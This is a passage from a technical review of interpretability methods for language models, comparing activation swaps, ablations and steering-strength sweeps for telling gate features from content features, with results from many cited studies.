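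The target in step 4 determines whether the search looks for a gate or content. For a gate, the target should be the answer that the recipient's content gives in the donor's gate state. For content, it should be the answer that the donor's content gives in the recipient's gate state. A search that always rewards the donor's own answer can distinguish the two only if the inputs in each pair differ in gate state or content, but not both.

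Wu and colleagues compare DAS with probing on sentences such as "Sarah walked because she", using 47 typically male and 10 typically female names. A linear probe on Pythia-6.9B recovered the gender with 100% accuracy from almost every component they tried. One-dimensional DAS succeeded at far fewer layers and positions, as we'd expect if the model copies the information widely but uses it in only a few places. However, the task can't distinguish a content feature for gender from a feature that promotes "she", because the only answers are "he" and "she" and both features predict the same output.

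Swapping a learned subspace should be compared with swapping a random one. In the experiment with the cup and the painting, Steele and colleagues found that swapping one learned dimension in Qwen2.5-3B produced the painting's colour in 88% of held-out cases, and swapping four produced it every time. But swapping one random dimension produced it in 58%, because the swap leaked the colour through any direction. The learned dimension therefore added about 30 percentage points over the random one.

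Steele and colleagues call the subspace a router, meaning that it selects which context the model reads from while a separate slot stores the colour. They trained an eight-dimensional subspace on one type of context, such as a hypothetical, and applied it unchanged to others, such as a belief or a memory. In Qwen2.5-3B, swapping it changed the answer in 81–85% of cases, against 28–38% for random subspaces of the same size. This is good evidence that the contexts share a mechanism, but weaker evidence that the subspace is a pure selector, because the stimuli used four colours and a few dimensions could encode the colour itself. A donor whose colours don't appear in the recipient would test this, since a pure selector should still produce the recipient's own painted colour.

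The subspace that DAS finds also depends on which outcome it is trained to change. In another test on Qwen, the prompt said that blue and green things go to Anna, and red and brown things to Ben. A subspace trained to change the reported colour did so every time and never changed who received the object. A subspace trained to change the recipient did so every time, but it also changed the reported colour in 32% of cases. Each of these results came from one training run, and the separation was less clean in a second model, Falcon3-3B. Still, a DAS subspace for "the colour" may cover only one of the ways a model uses the colour.

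### One number for text or memory

Minder and colleagues used a one-dimensional version of DAS on the residual stream after layer 16, at the last position. The two inputs in each training pair differed only in the instruction, and they trained the direction so that swapping its value would make the model give the donor's answer. They kept only pairs for which the model already answered correctly under both instructions.

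Such training leaves open whether the direction carries the gate or the finished answer. The next experiment does much to settle this. It removed the instruction from the prompt, used no donor, and set the component along the learned direction to 6 for "use the text" and −6 for "use memory", with the same two values for every question. The constant 6 can't specify London for one prompt and Tunisia for another, so the recipient must have supplied the answer. The result also rules out a feature that directly promotes particular tokens, since no fixed set of tokens would be right across the dataset.

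A question counted as correct only if the model gave the text's answer at one setting and the remembered answer at the other. The fine-tuned model got 83% of questions right, compared with 95% when it had the written instruction and no intervention. The 12-point gap may arise because some information about the instruction lies outside this direction or reaches the last position after layer 16.

The same direction also worked in some models that had no fine-tuning on the task. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 73% with it when the prompt had no examples, far more than with written instructions. In the base model, which has no instruction tuning, the direction beat written instructions when the prompt included ten worked examples. With no examples, the base model scored 0%, which Minder and colleagues attribute to its lack of instruction tuning. The direction was also relatively ineffective in a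 base model that they had fine-tuned on the task, perhaps because that model's weights had moved furthest from those of the model in which they found the direction.

Evidence also suggests that the models set this value themselves. Across versions of Llama with different training and prompts, task accuracy correlated at 0.908 with the gap between the average values under the two instructions. The same method found working directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-v0.3 7B, with correlations above 0.87. The constants were −100 and 150 in Gemma but 5 and −5 in Mistral.

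These results make the direction a good candidate for a gate that selects between two computations, but they don't show that either computation stops. At −6 the text's answer might still affect the logits but be outweighed by a strengthened answer from memory. The interaction contrast could detect this, but accuracy on printed answers can't. It is also uncertain how much the selected computation includes. On arithmetic problems the models did better when the text gave the final result, as in "(5+1)/2 = 7", than when it changed an intermediate step, as in "5+1 = 8". The setting for "text" may therefore favour copying from the text more than reasoning with it.

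### Later tests of the choice between text and memory

*Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025) tested a different use for the direction. The paper concerns errors that arise when a model's expectation of a likely answer overrides the correct one. It repeated the original analysis with the same set-up to test whether a shift towards the context would reduce this reliance on expectations. The shift had minimal effect on performance, and shifts of other strengths only lowered accuracy. So "memory" in the original experiment probably means a competing remembered fact, not every influence of what the model learned in training.

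Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, studied a related choice with a stricter design, though they did not test the 2024 direction. They varied how firmly a text states a false claim, for example "The grass is definitely purple" against an "unverified rumor" that it is purple. Models follow the firm version more often. To find a direction for this authority, they took the difference in average activations between firm and tentative versions of prompts where the text agreed with the model's memory. Both versions of these prompts lead to the same answer, so the direction is unlikely to encode a difference between answers.

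They then took pairs in which text and memory conflicted and swapped the natural values along the authority direction at eight layers. If p(H) and p(L) are the rates at which the model follows firm and tentative claims, their score is

gap closure = [ (p(L←H) − p(L)) + (p(H) − p(H←L)) ] / (p(H) − p(L))

where L←H means a tentative prompt with the firm prompt's value. A score of 100% means that the two edited groups no longer differ, and a complete exchange of behaviour would score 200%. The swaps scored 68% in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B, and random directions scored about zero. In Qwen, then, each swap moved behaviour about a third of the way to the other condition. That is a real contribution from values that the model produces on ordinary text, but most of the effect of authority remains unexplained.

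How specific the effect looked depended on the control. Shih and colleagues compared the authority direction with random directions and with directions drawn from differences between real activations. Its effect was 18 times that of the best difference direction in Qwen, but only 2.9 times in Llama and 2.2 times in OLMo. Swapping a larger subspace can change the answer without isolating the intended variable. Adding dimensions raised the effect considerably in Qwen, but subspaces fitted with shuffled authority labels did as well or better. With two dimensions, all 99 shuffled versions matched or exceeded the real one.

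They also tested separately whether the direction and the value carry over to a new task. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from those questions closed 57% of the gap, while the direction learned from colour questions closed 9%. Keeping the materials direction but inserting values measured on colour prompts closed 68%. Averages over many firm or tentative prompts worked about as well as values from individual donors, but assigning values without regard to authority reduced the effect to 8%. This pattern is expected if the feature is a gate, because only the donor's state should matter. The direction's poor transfer is evidence against a single direction that selects between text and memory in every task, at least for authority.

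Steering tentative prompts by adding the direction raised the logit of the text's answer by 5.96 on average and lowered the remembered answer's logit by 8.17. Of twelve possible colours, the one named in the text gained the most in 76% of cases. This is further evidence about the feature's role, because a feature that promoted one particular colour would raise that colour's logit regardless of which colour the text named.

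### Replacing the operation, the operand and the language

Most of the context-or-memory experiments vary a selector with two settings. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They identified separate groups of features for three factors: the operation (finding an opposite), the operand ("small") and the language. They then suppressed one group at a time and activated a replacement group taken from another prompt.

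The operand features behaved as content features. The experiment replaced the size features on the token for "small" with temperature features from an English prompt about "hot". In all three languages, the model then gave the opposite of "hot" in the recipient prompt's language. The swap changed the word being asked about but left the operation and the output language unchanged. Because the edit was made early, on the operand's own token, it probably did not carry over a finished answer.

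Lindsey and colleagues also ran a content swap on the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Replacing features for Texas with features for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. The donor prompt, about Oakland, also had Sacramento as its answer, so the output alone couldn't show whether the experiment had swapped the state or the answer. The argument that these are content features depends on the separate group of features they had identified for saying "Sacramento". A cleaner test would use a donor prompt that mentioned California but whose answer was something other than its capital.

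To change the operation, researchers took recipient prompts that asked for the antonym of "small" in different languages. At the last position, in the middle layers, they replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English donor prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in each recipient's language. The features for saying "large" became weaker, while features earlier in the circuit did not change. The swapped features seem to select a computation, since the same operand now leads to a different kind of result. However, the donor also asked about "small", so the swap could have transferred the concept of littleness along with the operation. If the features only select the operation, the recipient should still give a synonym of "small" when the donor asks for a synonym of "fast".

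The antonym features seem to work mainly by changing where attention heads attend, not by adding directly to the features for "large", which also fits selection. The circuit graphs did not show this step because they freeze attention patterns, and Lindsey and colleagues present this omission as a concrete weakness of the method. But "opposite" and "synonym" could still be two inputs to one general lookup, like "capital" and "language", unless different components handle them.

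The operation swap worked only at an unnatural strength. The researchers set the synonym features to six times their activation in the donor prompt, and the answer changed at about four times that activation in all three languages. Because the swap did not exchange natural values, it is stronger evidence that these features can redirect the computation than that they do so at their usual strength.

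The output language is the hardest of the three to classify. Replacing the early features that detect the prompt's language changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning. These features may select among routes to different vocabularies, with English as the default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the multilingual features for "large" act more strongly on English words than on others, and features for English quotation marks work partly by suppressing features that suppress the English word.

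But the printed answers would look the same if language features only promoted words in their language. Suppose the concept of largeness adds 5 to the logits of "large", "grand" and the Chinese word, and the French features add 4 to every French word. "Grand" then scores 9, "large" 5 and "petit" 4. Replacing the French features with Chinese ones would make the Chinese word score highest, even though neither signal changes the other's effect. Lindsey and colleagues did find features for saying a particular word in a particular language, which suggests that the model combines the signals before the output. The interaction contrast between operand and language would show whether the two signals interact or simply add.

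## Comparing removal with replacement

A swap shows only the effect of what differs between donor and recipient. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between them can locate the components that handle the two politicians, but not a component that makes the model answer with a country in both cases. Removing that component would reveal its effect, but removal also has an effect when a component matters only because of the particular value it carries.

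A single importance score therefore combines whether the computation needs a component at all with whether it uses the component's particular value. Suppose a component adds m + c to the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one, where m is the same on every prompt and c varies around an average of zero. Zeroing the component removes both parts, while a swap changes only c. Suppose one component has m = 3 and c = +1 or −1, and another has m = 0 and c = +4 or −4. On a recipient where c is positive, zeroing either component lowers the logit difference by 4, so they look equally important. Swapping in a donor where c is negative lowers it by 2 for the first component and by 8 for the second.

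### What each kind of ablation leaves in place

Ablation methods differ in the value they insert. Besides zero and mean ablation, researchers use resample ablation and counterfactual ablation. Resample ablation inserts the component's value on another prompt drawn at random, while counterfactual ablation inserts its value on a paired prompt that lacks the task-relevant information. Both use interchange interventions to delete information. Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), inserts the constant that keeps the model's outputs closest to the originals on average.

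As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out, mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the reference prompts and preserve whatever is constant. This helps a researcher who wants to ignore general grammar processing, for example. It also means that the choice of reference prompts determines whether these methods can detect a gate:

| Ablation | Component with a constant output | Gate open on every reference prompt | Gate open on half of them |
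|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Removed | Closed, or at a value the model never uses | Closed, or at a value the model never uses |
| Mean | Unchanged | Open | Between open and closed |
| Resample | Unchanged | Open | In the wrong state about half the time |
| Counterfactual | Unchanged | Open | Changed only if the paired prompt changes it |
| Optimal | Unchanged | Open | At whichever constant does the least damage |

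*The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation inserts the average activation, whereas resample ablation averages the effects of inserting different activations. The two methods differ most for a gate with two settings, because only the average activation can fall between those settings.

Li and Janson separate two ways an inserted value can do harm. It can delete information the model needed, or it can "spoof" later layers, either by making the prompt look like a different one or by conflicting with the rest of the activations. They compared the methods in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, which means completing sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resample ablation. All four methods remove everything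 the component carried about the prompt, so the extra loss under the other three, almost nine-tenths of the total for zero ablation, must come from the values they insert.

Optimal ablation is thus a good test of whether the model uses information that varies. But it can't detect an always-open gate or a constant supporting component, because the best constant is the value the component already has. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) instead used zero ablation to study attention heads, because the practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished between groups of heads. It treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs a head when the alternative is complete removal. Another precaution is to repeat an experiment with a different ablation, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does by rerunning its zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation.

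### Two indices for one component

In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) apply removal and replacement to the same component on the same prompts. They divide a model into one attention group and one MLP group per layer, and edit the vector a group writes to the residual stream at the last position of the prompt. The outcome Y is the answer margin, the logit of the correct answer minus that of a wrong alternative.

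Each recipient prompt gets a donor from among its ten nearest neighbours in the prompt set. Two prompts are near each other if they have similar answer margins and the model's layers make direct contributions of similar size to the logits on both. The aim is to keep the donor's activations realistic for the recipient while letting their content differ, so the matching does not control the state of any gate.

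For each pair, Guo and colleagues run the recipient unedited, then with the donor's vector in place of the group's own, and then with zeros in its place. They compute

swap index = mean[(Y − Y_swap)²] / (2 Var(Y))

zero index = mean[(Y − Y_zero)²] / (2 Var(Y))

δ = swap index − zero index

The denominator sets the scale because the margins of two independently drawn prompts have a mean squared difference of 2 Var(Y), so a swap index of 1 would mean that replacing one group's output moves the margin as much as replacing the whole prompt. If δ is positive, giving the group a wrong value does more damage than removing its output, and Guo and colleagues call the group a content-transport channel. They call it a deletion-sensitive substrate if δ is negative, meaning that removal does more damage.

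To estimate uncertainty, they resample the pairs with replacement 1,000 times and recompute the indices each time. This bootstrap keeps the three margins from each pair together because the swap and zero effects on one prompt are likely to be correlated. The spread of the results gives a 95% confidence interval for δ.

The indices come from Sobol sensitivity analysis, which divides an output's variance among its inputs. An ideal Sobol index can't exceed 1, so Guo and colleagues treat any estimate above 1 as a warning that the edit may have put the model off-distribution, and they don't interpret such estimates. The warning makes more sense for swaps than for removal, because the limit applies when a component's value is redrawn from its own distribution. If a component adds 3 to every margin and the margins have a variance of 4, removing it gives an index of 9/8 even if nothing abnormal happens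 in later layers.

Guo and colleagues also show what the sign of δ means in a simplified model, where a group's output is a varying content part plus a constant part and the margin responds linearly to both. Let C be the variance that the content part adds to the margin, and let N be the square of the constant part's contribution. Then, approximately,

swap index = C / Var(Y)

zero index = (C + N) / (2 Var(Y))

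δ = (C − N) / (2 Var(Y))

A swap removes the recipient's content and also adds the donor's, so its effect includes C twice. In the earlier example, δ is negative for the component with m = 3, where C = 1 and N = 9, and positive for the component with m = 0, where C = 16 and N = 0. The sign of δ shows whether C or N is larger, but the smaller one can still matter.

### The first MLP layer in factual recall

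Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, and the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 500 pairs per task. On one factual prompt, "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", GPT-2 small ranks "Yahoo" first. When they replaced the output of the first MLP layer with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in", "Yahoo" fell to 95th.

Across all the factual pairs, this MLP had the highest swap index of the model's 24 groups. On standard scores, it ranked 9th by zero ablation, 11th by its direct contribution to the logits, and 13th by AtP*, a gradient-based estimate of patching effects. Its swap index was 0.103 higher than its zero index (δ) and 2.31 times as large, so the zero index was about 0.08 and the swap index about 0.18.

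Much of the first MLP's jump from ninth place to first comes from how the rankings were scored. The zero-ablation ranking used the average drop in the margin, in which rises and falls cancel, while the swap ranking used the average squared change. On the squared scale, the first MLP also ranks first under removal. Every other group had a swap index of at most about 0.06, and the most negative δ was −0.007, so no other zero index could be above about 0.07. The ratio of 2.31 within the first MLP is better evidence than the change in rank that replacement differs from removal.

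Even that ratio of replacement to removal effects needs careful interpretation, because swapping pure content should already have twice the effect of removing it. In the simplified model, the ratio can't exceed 2, apart from approximation error. The GPT-2 result is close to this limit, and other controls are also consistent with a component that carries mostly content. Replacing the MLP's output with Gaussian noise gave an index of 0.101, a little over half the 0.181 for matched donors, which is roughly what we'd expect if noise mainly deletes the recipient's content without supplying any of its own.

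Mean ablation gave a similar figure, 0.103, and δ stayed positive when Guo and colleagues used it instead of zero ablation. They describe mean ablation as the gentler of the two, but zero ablation gave only 0.078 on the same pairs. In the simplified model, zero ablation can never do less damage than mean ablation, so the model leaves out something that affects this result.

The finding held across three random seeds in GPT-2 small but less clearly in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In Qwen, swapping had the largest effect in the first attention layer, but δ there was strongly negative, which by the method's criterion makes the layer mainly a substrate. The first MLP had a positive but modest δ and a ratio of 5.37. A ratio so far above 2 suggests that the donor's vector caused damage that the simplified model doesn't account for, perhaps by conflicting with the recipient's other activations.

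Guo and colleagues also tested whether the swap ranking identifies useful components. They kept two of GPT-2 small's 24 groups and zeroed the other 22 at the answer position. Keeping the two groups with the highest swap indices, the first MLP and attention layer 9 (counting from 0), gave 70.0% accuracy. Keeping the top two by zero ablation gave 57.4%, and the intact model scored 91.2%. With four groups kept, the zero-ablation ranking gave slightly higher accuracy, and with eight the two rankings were nearly equal.

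### What the early signal carries

Guo and colleagues varied what the donor and recipient had in common to find out what kind of content a swap transfers. Each factual prompt has a subject, such as Yahoo! Tech, and a relation, such as ownership. If a site carries the relation, a donor with the same relation but a different subject should have little effect on the answer.

For the first MLP, the swap index was 0.214 when both subject and relation differed. It fell to 0.081 when the relation was the same, but only to 0.172 when the subject was the same. In attention layer 9, by contrast, the index fell from 0.067 when both differed to 0.014 when the subject was the same, but changed little when the relation was the same. Guo and colleagues conclude that the early MLP carries the relation and the later attention layer retrieves information about the subject. In the last three attention layers,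 the head with the largest swap effect was one that earlier research had linked to factual recall.

The early result may have a simpler explanation. Only one attention layer comes before the first MLP, so the MLP's output at the last position probably depends heavily on the last word. Prompts that share a relation often share an ending, such as "owned by" or "found in". A useful control would be a donor with the same relation but a different final word.

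The MLP may not be a content feature as defined here, even if it is called a content-transport channel. The relation might select which computation runs on the subject, as in the earlier choice between a country's capital and its language. Neither the swap index nor the mediation scores measure which answer replaces the correct one. A gate that is open in the recipient and closed in the donor would also have a high swap index.

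A further experiment tested whether the early signal acts through later layers. After swapping the first MLP's output, Guo and colleagues held the late attention and MLP outputs at the swapped position at their values from the unedited run. They measured

recovered share = 1 − mean[(Y − Y_clamp)²] / mean[(Y − Y_swap)²]

where Y_clamp is the margin with both edits in place. This clamping recovered 0.82 of the squared change, with a 95% interval from 0.77 to 0.86. Late MLPs accounted for 0.57 on their own and late attention for 0.17, with 0.08 shared between them. If the first MLP had simply promoted certain output tokens through the residual stream, its effect would have survived the clamp. The result is good evidence against that, but gates and content features both act through later layers, so it doesn't favour one over the other.

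On indirect object identification, the pattern reversed. The first MLP had a δ of −0.122, while attention layers 9 and 10 had +0.446 and +0.237. Swapping layer 9's output made the donor's names interfere with the answer. The MLP's result may have reversed because these prompts tend to end in the same word, "to". The first MLP would then write nearly the same vector on every prompt, so swapping its output would change little. A δ value describes a component only on the task and with the set of donors used to measure it.

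### Why a deletion-sensitive component may not be a gate

A negative δ can come from a gate or from any fixed supporting component, so it isn't enough to identify a gate. If a gate is open in both donor and recipient, swapping it does nothing and removing it can stop the computation. The same is true of an attention head that writes the same vector on every input. In the simplified model, an always-open gate and a fixed supporting component both count towards N.

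Matching donors to recipients by margin makes this confusion more likely, because closing a gate usually lowers the margin of the answer that depends on it. A donor with a similar margin therefore tends to have the gate in the same state as the recipient.

Telling a gate from a supporting component takes an additional test, with donors in the opposite gate state. For a recipient whose gate is open, the predictions are:

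| Site | Swap from an open donor with different content | Zero ablation | Swap from a closed donor with different content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | No change | Default response, if zero acts as closed | Default response |
| Fixed supporting component | No change | Damaged output | No change |
| Content feature | Donor's content | No particular content | Donor's content |

The reverse swap, from an open donor into a closed recipient, is again the most informative. A fixed supporting component has the same value in both runs, so swapping it can't release the recipient's own content.

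*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), which studies how a language model makes choices involving pain and pleasure, contains an example of the ambiguous pattern. Replacing the residual stream at one site with the average for either the pain or the pleasure class left the logit margin between two options at 1.25, while ablation lowered it to 1.125. Since the margin stayed the same with either average, the site looks more like a weak support than a gate that responds to the difference between pain and pleasure. But the effect was tiny, and all measurements within each condition were identical, so the result is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

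Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, analyses the same contrast with donors in the opposite state. Suppose a component contributes βα to the score that decides between two answers, where α depends on the prompt. Then

change from a swap = β(α_donor − α_recipient)

change from removal = −β α_recipient

A swap measures the difference in a component between two prompts, while removal measures the component's level on one of them, so either measurement can be large when the other is small. Suppose β is 1, the recipient's score is −1, and the answer changes if the score rises above zero. If several components each have α = −0.5 in the recipient and 1 in the donor, swapping any one of them adds 1.5, which raises the score to 0.5 and changes the answer. Removing any one adds only 0.5, which leaves the score at −0.5 and the answer unchanged.

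Khemais trained small transformers on a task with a built-in gate. Each prompt lists pairs of keys and values, then gives a marker and a key. One marker means the model should look up the key as shown. The other means the key is in a fixed code, so the model must decode it first. In one network, swapping the first MLP's output between prompts with opposite markers changed the answer in 85% of test pairs. Ablating the weights that feed the same site still left 57% of the answers correct.

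The kinds of errors the model makes after ablation are more informative than how many it makes. In 99.3% of outputs, the model either answered correctly or gave a literal reading, in which it looks up the displayed key without decoding it. The ablation had disabled the choice to decode but left the lookup intact, as closing a gate should. Damage to a component that supported the lookup itself would have produced other kinds of errors.

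Removal doesn't always close a gate, however. In another of Khemais's networks, ablating one attention head made the model decode already literal keys on 93% of the relevant prompts, as if the gate were stuck open. When the same head was ablated together with its layer's MLP, the model instead read coded keys literally 97.7% of the time. A researcher who knew only that these components were important could not have predicted which way the network would fail. In a swap, the researcher knows the donor's state in advance.

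### Compensation by later layers

Removal can also make a component look less important than it is if other components compensate, as backup heads do for the name movers in GPT-2 small. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate from *The Hydra Effect* that backup components restore about 70% of the lost contribution to the logits. The distortion is larger on a squared index, because if only 30% of the effect remains, the index falls to 0.3², or 9%, of what it would have been without compensation. If later layers compensate more for a missing value than for a wrong one, a supporting component could even have a positive δ.

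Guo and colleagues' clamping experiment prevents late layers from reacting, but they clamped after the swap, which showed how the signal travels. Clamping after zeroing would not cleanly correct for the late layers' reaction, because it would also block their normal use of the component. A narrower control would hold only the known backup components at their original values, much as Vaidyanathan and colleagues did for the name movers.

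A small effect of removal doesn't prove compensation either. In Khemais's example with several components, no component reacts when another is removed. The answer stays the same because the remaining components are already enough to support it.

### Edits that put the model off-distribution

Both removal and replacement carry this risk. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), circuits extracted with zero ablation needed more components to keep performing well, probably because zeroing even irrelevant components disturbed later ones. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different ways of corrupting a prompt could lead to different interpretations.

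Guo and colleagues use matched donors and the warning threshold of 1 to limit this problem. In GPT-2 small, the threshold flagged none of the 24 groups on factual recall, one on indirect object identification and two on induction, where the model continues a repeated pattern. All three flagged groups were in the first layer. In one flagged case, a swap moved the correct word from 1st to 3,408th place.

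They also varied how closely the donors matched. The first MLP's swap index on factual recall stayed between 0.124 and 0.189 whether the donor was the single nearest neighbour or a random prompt, so the result doesn't depend on the matching rule. But the threshold of 1 is a coarse check, because even Gaussian noise, which is not a natural activation, had an index of only 0.101.

Replacing activations with natural values can also produce unnatural combinations. *StateSwap* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added an untrained token to the end of multiple-choice questions and edited the residual stream at that token across a band of layers. One edit swapped the token's state between two versions of the same question, one asking for the correct option and the other asking which options to eliminate. After this swap, replies had a median similarity of 0.88 to the originals. Zeroing the state instead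 lowered the similarity to 0.66, and inserting randomly chosen natural states lowered it to 0.62.

The random states did at least as much damage as zeros, even though each was a value the model had produced at that layer. Gao and colleagues drew them independently for each layer, so the sequence probably matched no real prompt. Taking all the values from a single donor is safer when resample ablation covers several layers.

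## Varying the strength of a feature

Swaps and ablations each insert a single value, whereas a strength sweep steers along one direction at many strengths and records the output at each. Researchers call the plot of output against strength a dose-response curve, by analogy with drug trials. Its shape can distinguish roles that look the same at any one strength.

As a researcher increases the strength of a gate feature, the answer should stay at the default until the strength reaches a threshold, then change to whatever the recipient's own content produces. Increasing the strength further shouldn't change the answer again, because the gate doesn't carry a subject of its own. A content feature should move the answer further towards its own subject as its strength increases. For example, the more of a "Rome" direction a researcher adds, the more the answer should be about Rome, whichever city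 the recipient's text gives.

### Running a sweep

A sweep needs a range of strengths in both directions, including zero, and recipients with different content. For the France prompt, the predictions as the strength rises are:

| Direction that the researcher strengthens | Text gives London | Text gives Madrid |
|---|---|---|
| Gate, starting closed | Paris, then London | Paris, then Madrid |
| Content feature for Rome, gate open | London, then Rome | Madrid, then Rome |
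| Content feature for Rome, gate closed | Paris throughout | Paris throughout |
| Feature that promotes "Rome", gate open | London, then Rome | Madrid, then Rome |
| Feature that promotes "Rome", gate closed | Paris, then Rome | Paris, then Rome |

When the gate is open, the model gives the same answers whether the sweep varies a content feature or an output-promoting feature. To tell the two apart, the sweep has to include recipients whose gate is closed.

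A sweep of the logits adds information that the answers lack. Let s again be the logit of Rome minus the logit of London. At each strength α, the researcher runs one prompt whose text gives Rome and one whose text gives London, and computes

E(α) = s(α, Rome) − s(α, London)

E is the effect of the text at a given strength. In the earlier numerical example, E was 0 with the gate closed and 12 with it open, so for a gate the curve should rise from 0 to 12 and level off. An intermediate value such as 6 would mean that the gate opens gradually. If the direction only lowers the score of "Paris", E stays at 12 at every strength.

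Directions for single words often behave as expected of content features. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added such directions to Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) while it answered unrelated yes-or-no questions. As the strength increased, the model mentioned the added concept more often but did not answer "yes" more often. Steering towards one concept can also affect related ones. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering towards sadness while a model read a story also changed its estimate of how angry the story was.

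A content direction applied at high strength can imitate a switch of language. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that emotion directions made Qwen2.5 models produce Chinese words matching the target emotion once the strength reached 0.03, six times the recommended starting value. A researcher who checked only the output's language might have mistaken an emotion direction for a language gate.

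The range of strengths also matters, because a large enough edit makes any model produce garbled text. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), which steers models along a direction for pleasant or unpleasant content, counts a strength as usable only if at least 75% of the generated turns are coherent and the text has shifted in the intended direction. The paper measures the shift by running the text back through the model without the steering vector, so the measurement reflects the text and not the vector itself.

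Without a check on coherence, the onset of garbled text can look like a plateau. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) varies the strength of one neuron that makes replies colder. Three AI raters, who weren't told the strength, scored the replies as increasingly distant up to a strength of about 0.4, with some reversals. The neuron's effect was graded, and the scores stopped rising at 0.5 only because the replies had lost coherence and become vague.

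### Why printed answers show thresholds

A threshold in the printed answer is weak evidence of a gate, because almost any feature that changes the answer will produce one. Suppose that adding a direction at strength α makes the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "London" equal to −6 + 2α. If these are the only two candidates, the probability of Rome is 0.02 at α = 1, 0.12 at 2, 0.50 at 3, 0.88 at 4 and 0.98 at 5. A model that always prints the likeliest token switches from London to Rome at α = 3, but this threshold comes only from the step that turns logits into text.

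Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked the model whether it would say various statements typical of a personality such as narcissism. They varied both the steering strength and the number of examples in the prompt, and modelled the probability p of an in-character answer as

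log[p / (1 − p)] = a + bα + evidence from the examples

The constant a reflects the model's inclination before steering, and b is the effect of one unit of steering. The two influences add, but near the boundary a small change in either can change the behaviour abruptly. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. Bigelow and colleagues could recover the underlying line because they measured the logits of "Yes" and "No" instead of counting printed answers.

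Even a threshold followed by a stretch of steady answers can arise without a gate. Suppose the logit of "Paris" is 6 at every strength α, the logit of "London" is 2α, and the logit of "Rome" is 3α − 5. The model prints Paris up to α = 3, London from 3 to 5, and Rome after that. If the recipient's text gives London, the middle stretch looks like an open gate. Testing a recipient whose text gives Madrid would reveal the mistake, because this direction would still produce London.

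In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved that a token's probability usually rises and then falls as strength increases in a simplified model whose logits change linearly with strength. A token gains probability only while its logit rises faster than the probability-weighted average rate across the vocabulary. As strength grows, that average approaches the rate of the fastest-rising tokens, so every slower token eventually loses probability. Experiments on eleven language models matched these predictions. A single answer that appears and then disappears is therefore not evidence that the feature is a gate.

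Averaging over prompts can hide a threshold. If ten prompts each have a sharp threshold, spaced evenly from 1 to 10, the share of changed answers rises by 10 percentage points per unit of strength, and the average looks gradual. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026), which studies language models that generate text by diffusion, proves that no single strength may suit every example, because the most resistant one can need more steering than the others tolerate. Averaging over replies can also mislead. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), most replies near the threshold were either on topic or completely derailed, so an average score of 30 out of 100 described few of them. Plotting each prompt separately is safer.

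### Measuring the dose against the residual stream

Strengths are also hard to compare between models, since a value of 10 may be large for one residual stream and negligible for another. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, gives a common scale for interventions on single MLP neurons. An intervention adds tv to the stream r, where v is the neuron's output vector, and the dose is the length of this addition relative to the length of the stream:

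g = t‖v‖ / ‖r‖

At g = 1 the two are equally long. Because of normalisation, only the direction of the sum matters to the next layer. Liu measures this by the alignment, the cosine of the angle θ between the edited stream and v. Since v is usually almost perpendicular to r, the edited stream is the hypotenuse of a right triangle whose other sides have relative lengths 1 and g. Therefore

cos θ = g / √(1 + g²)

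In six models, the measured alignment matched this formula to two decimal places.

The trigger is the alignment at which the behaviour changes, and the collapse ceiling is the alignment at which the text degenerates into repetition or nonsense. The neuron is usable for coherent control only if the trigger is below the ceiling. Liu concedes that this condition is close to a definition. The empirical question is whether the trigger and the ceiling can be known in advance.

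To locate the ceiling, Liu dosed 24 random neurons in each model. The average collapse dose was between 1.37 and 1.65 in five Qwen and Llama models but only 0.31 in Gemma 3 4B. Switches of language or arithmetic operation have a trigger near 0.3, and solving the formula for g gives 0.3/√(1 − 0.09) ≈ 0.31. The numbers compare as follows:

| Point on the scale | Dose g | Alignment | Strength left to other signals |
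|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for a language or operator switch | 0.31 | 0.30 | 95% |
| Addition as long as the stream | 1.00 | 0.71 | 71% |
| Collapse, lowest Qwen or Llama average | 1.37 | 0.81 | 59% |
| Collapse, highest Qwen or Llama average | 1.65 | 0.86 | 52% |
| Collapse, Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.30 | 96% |

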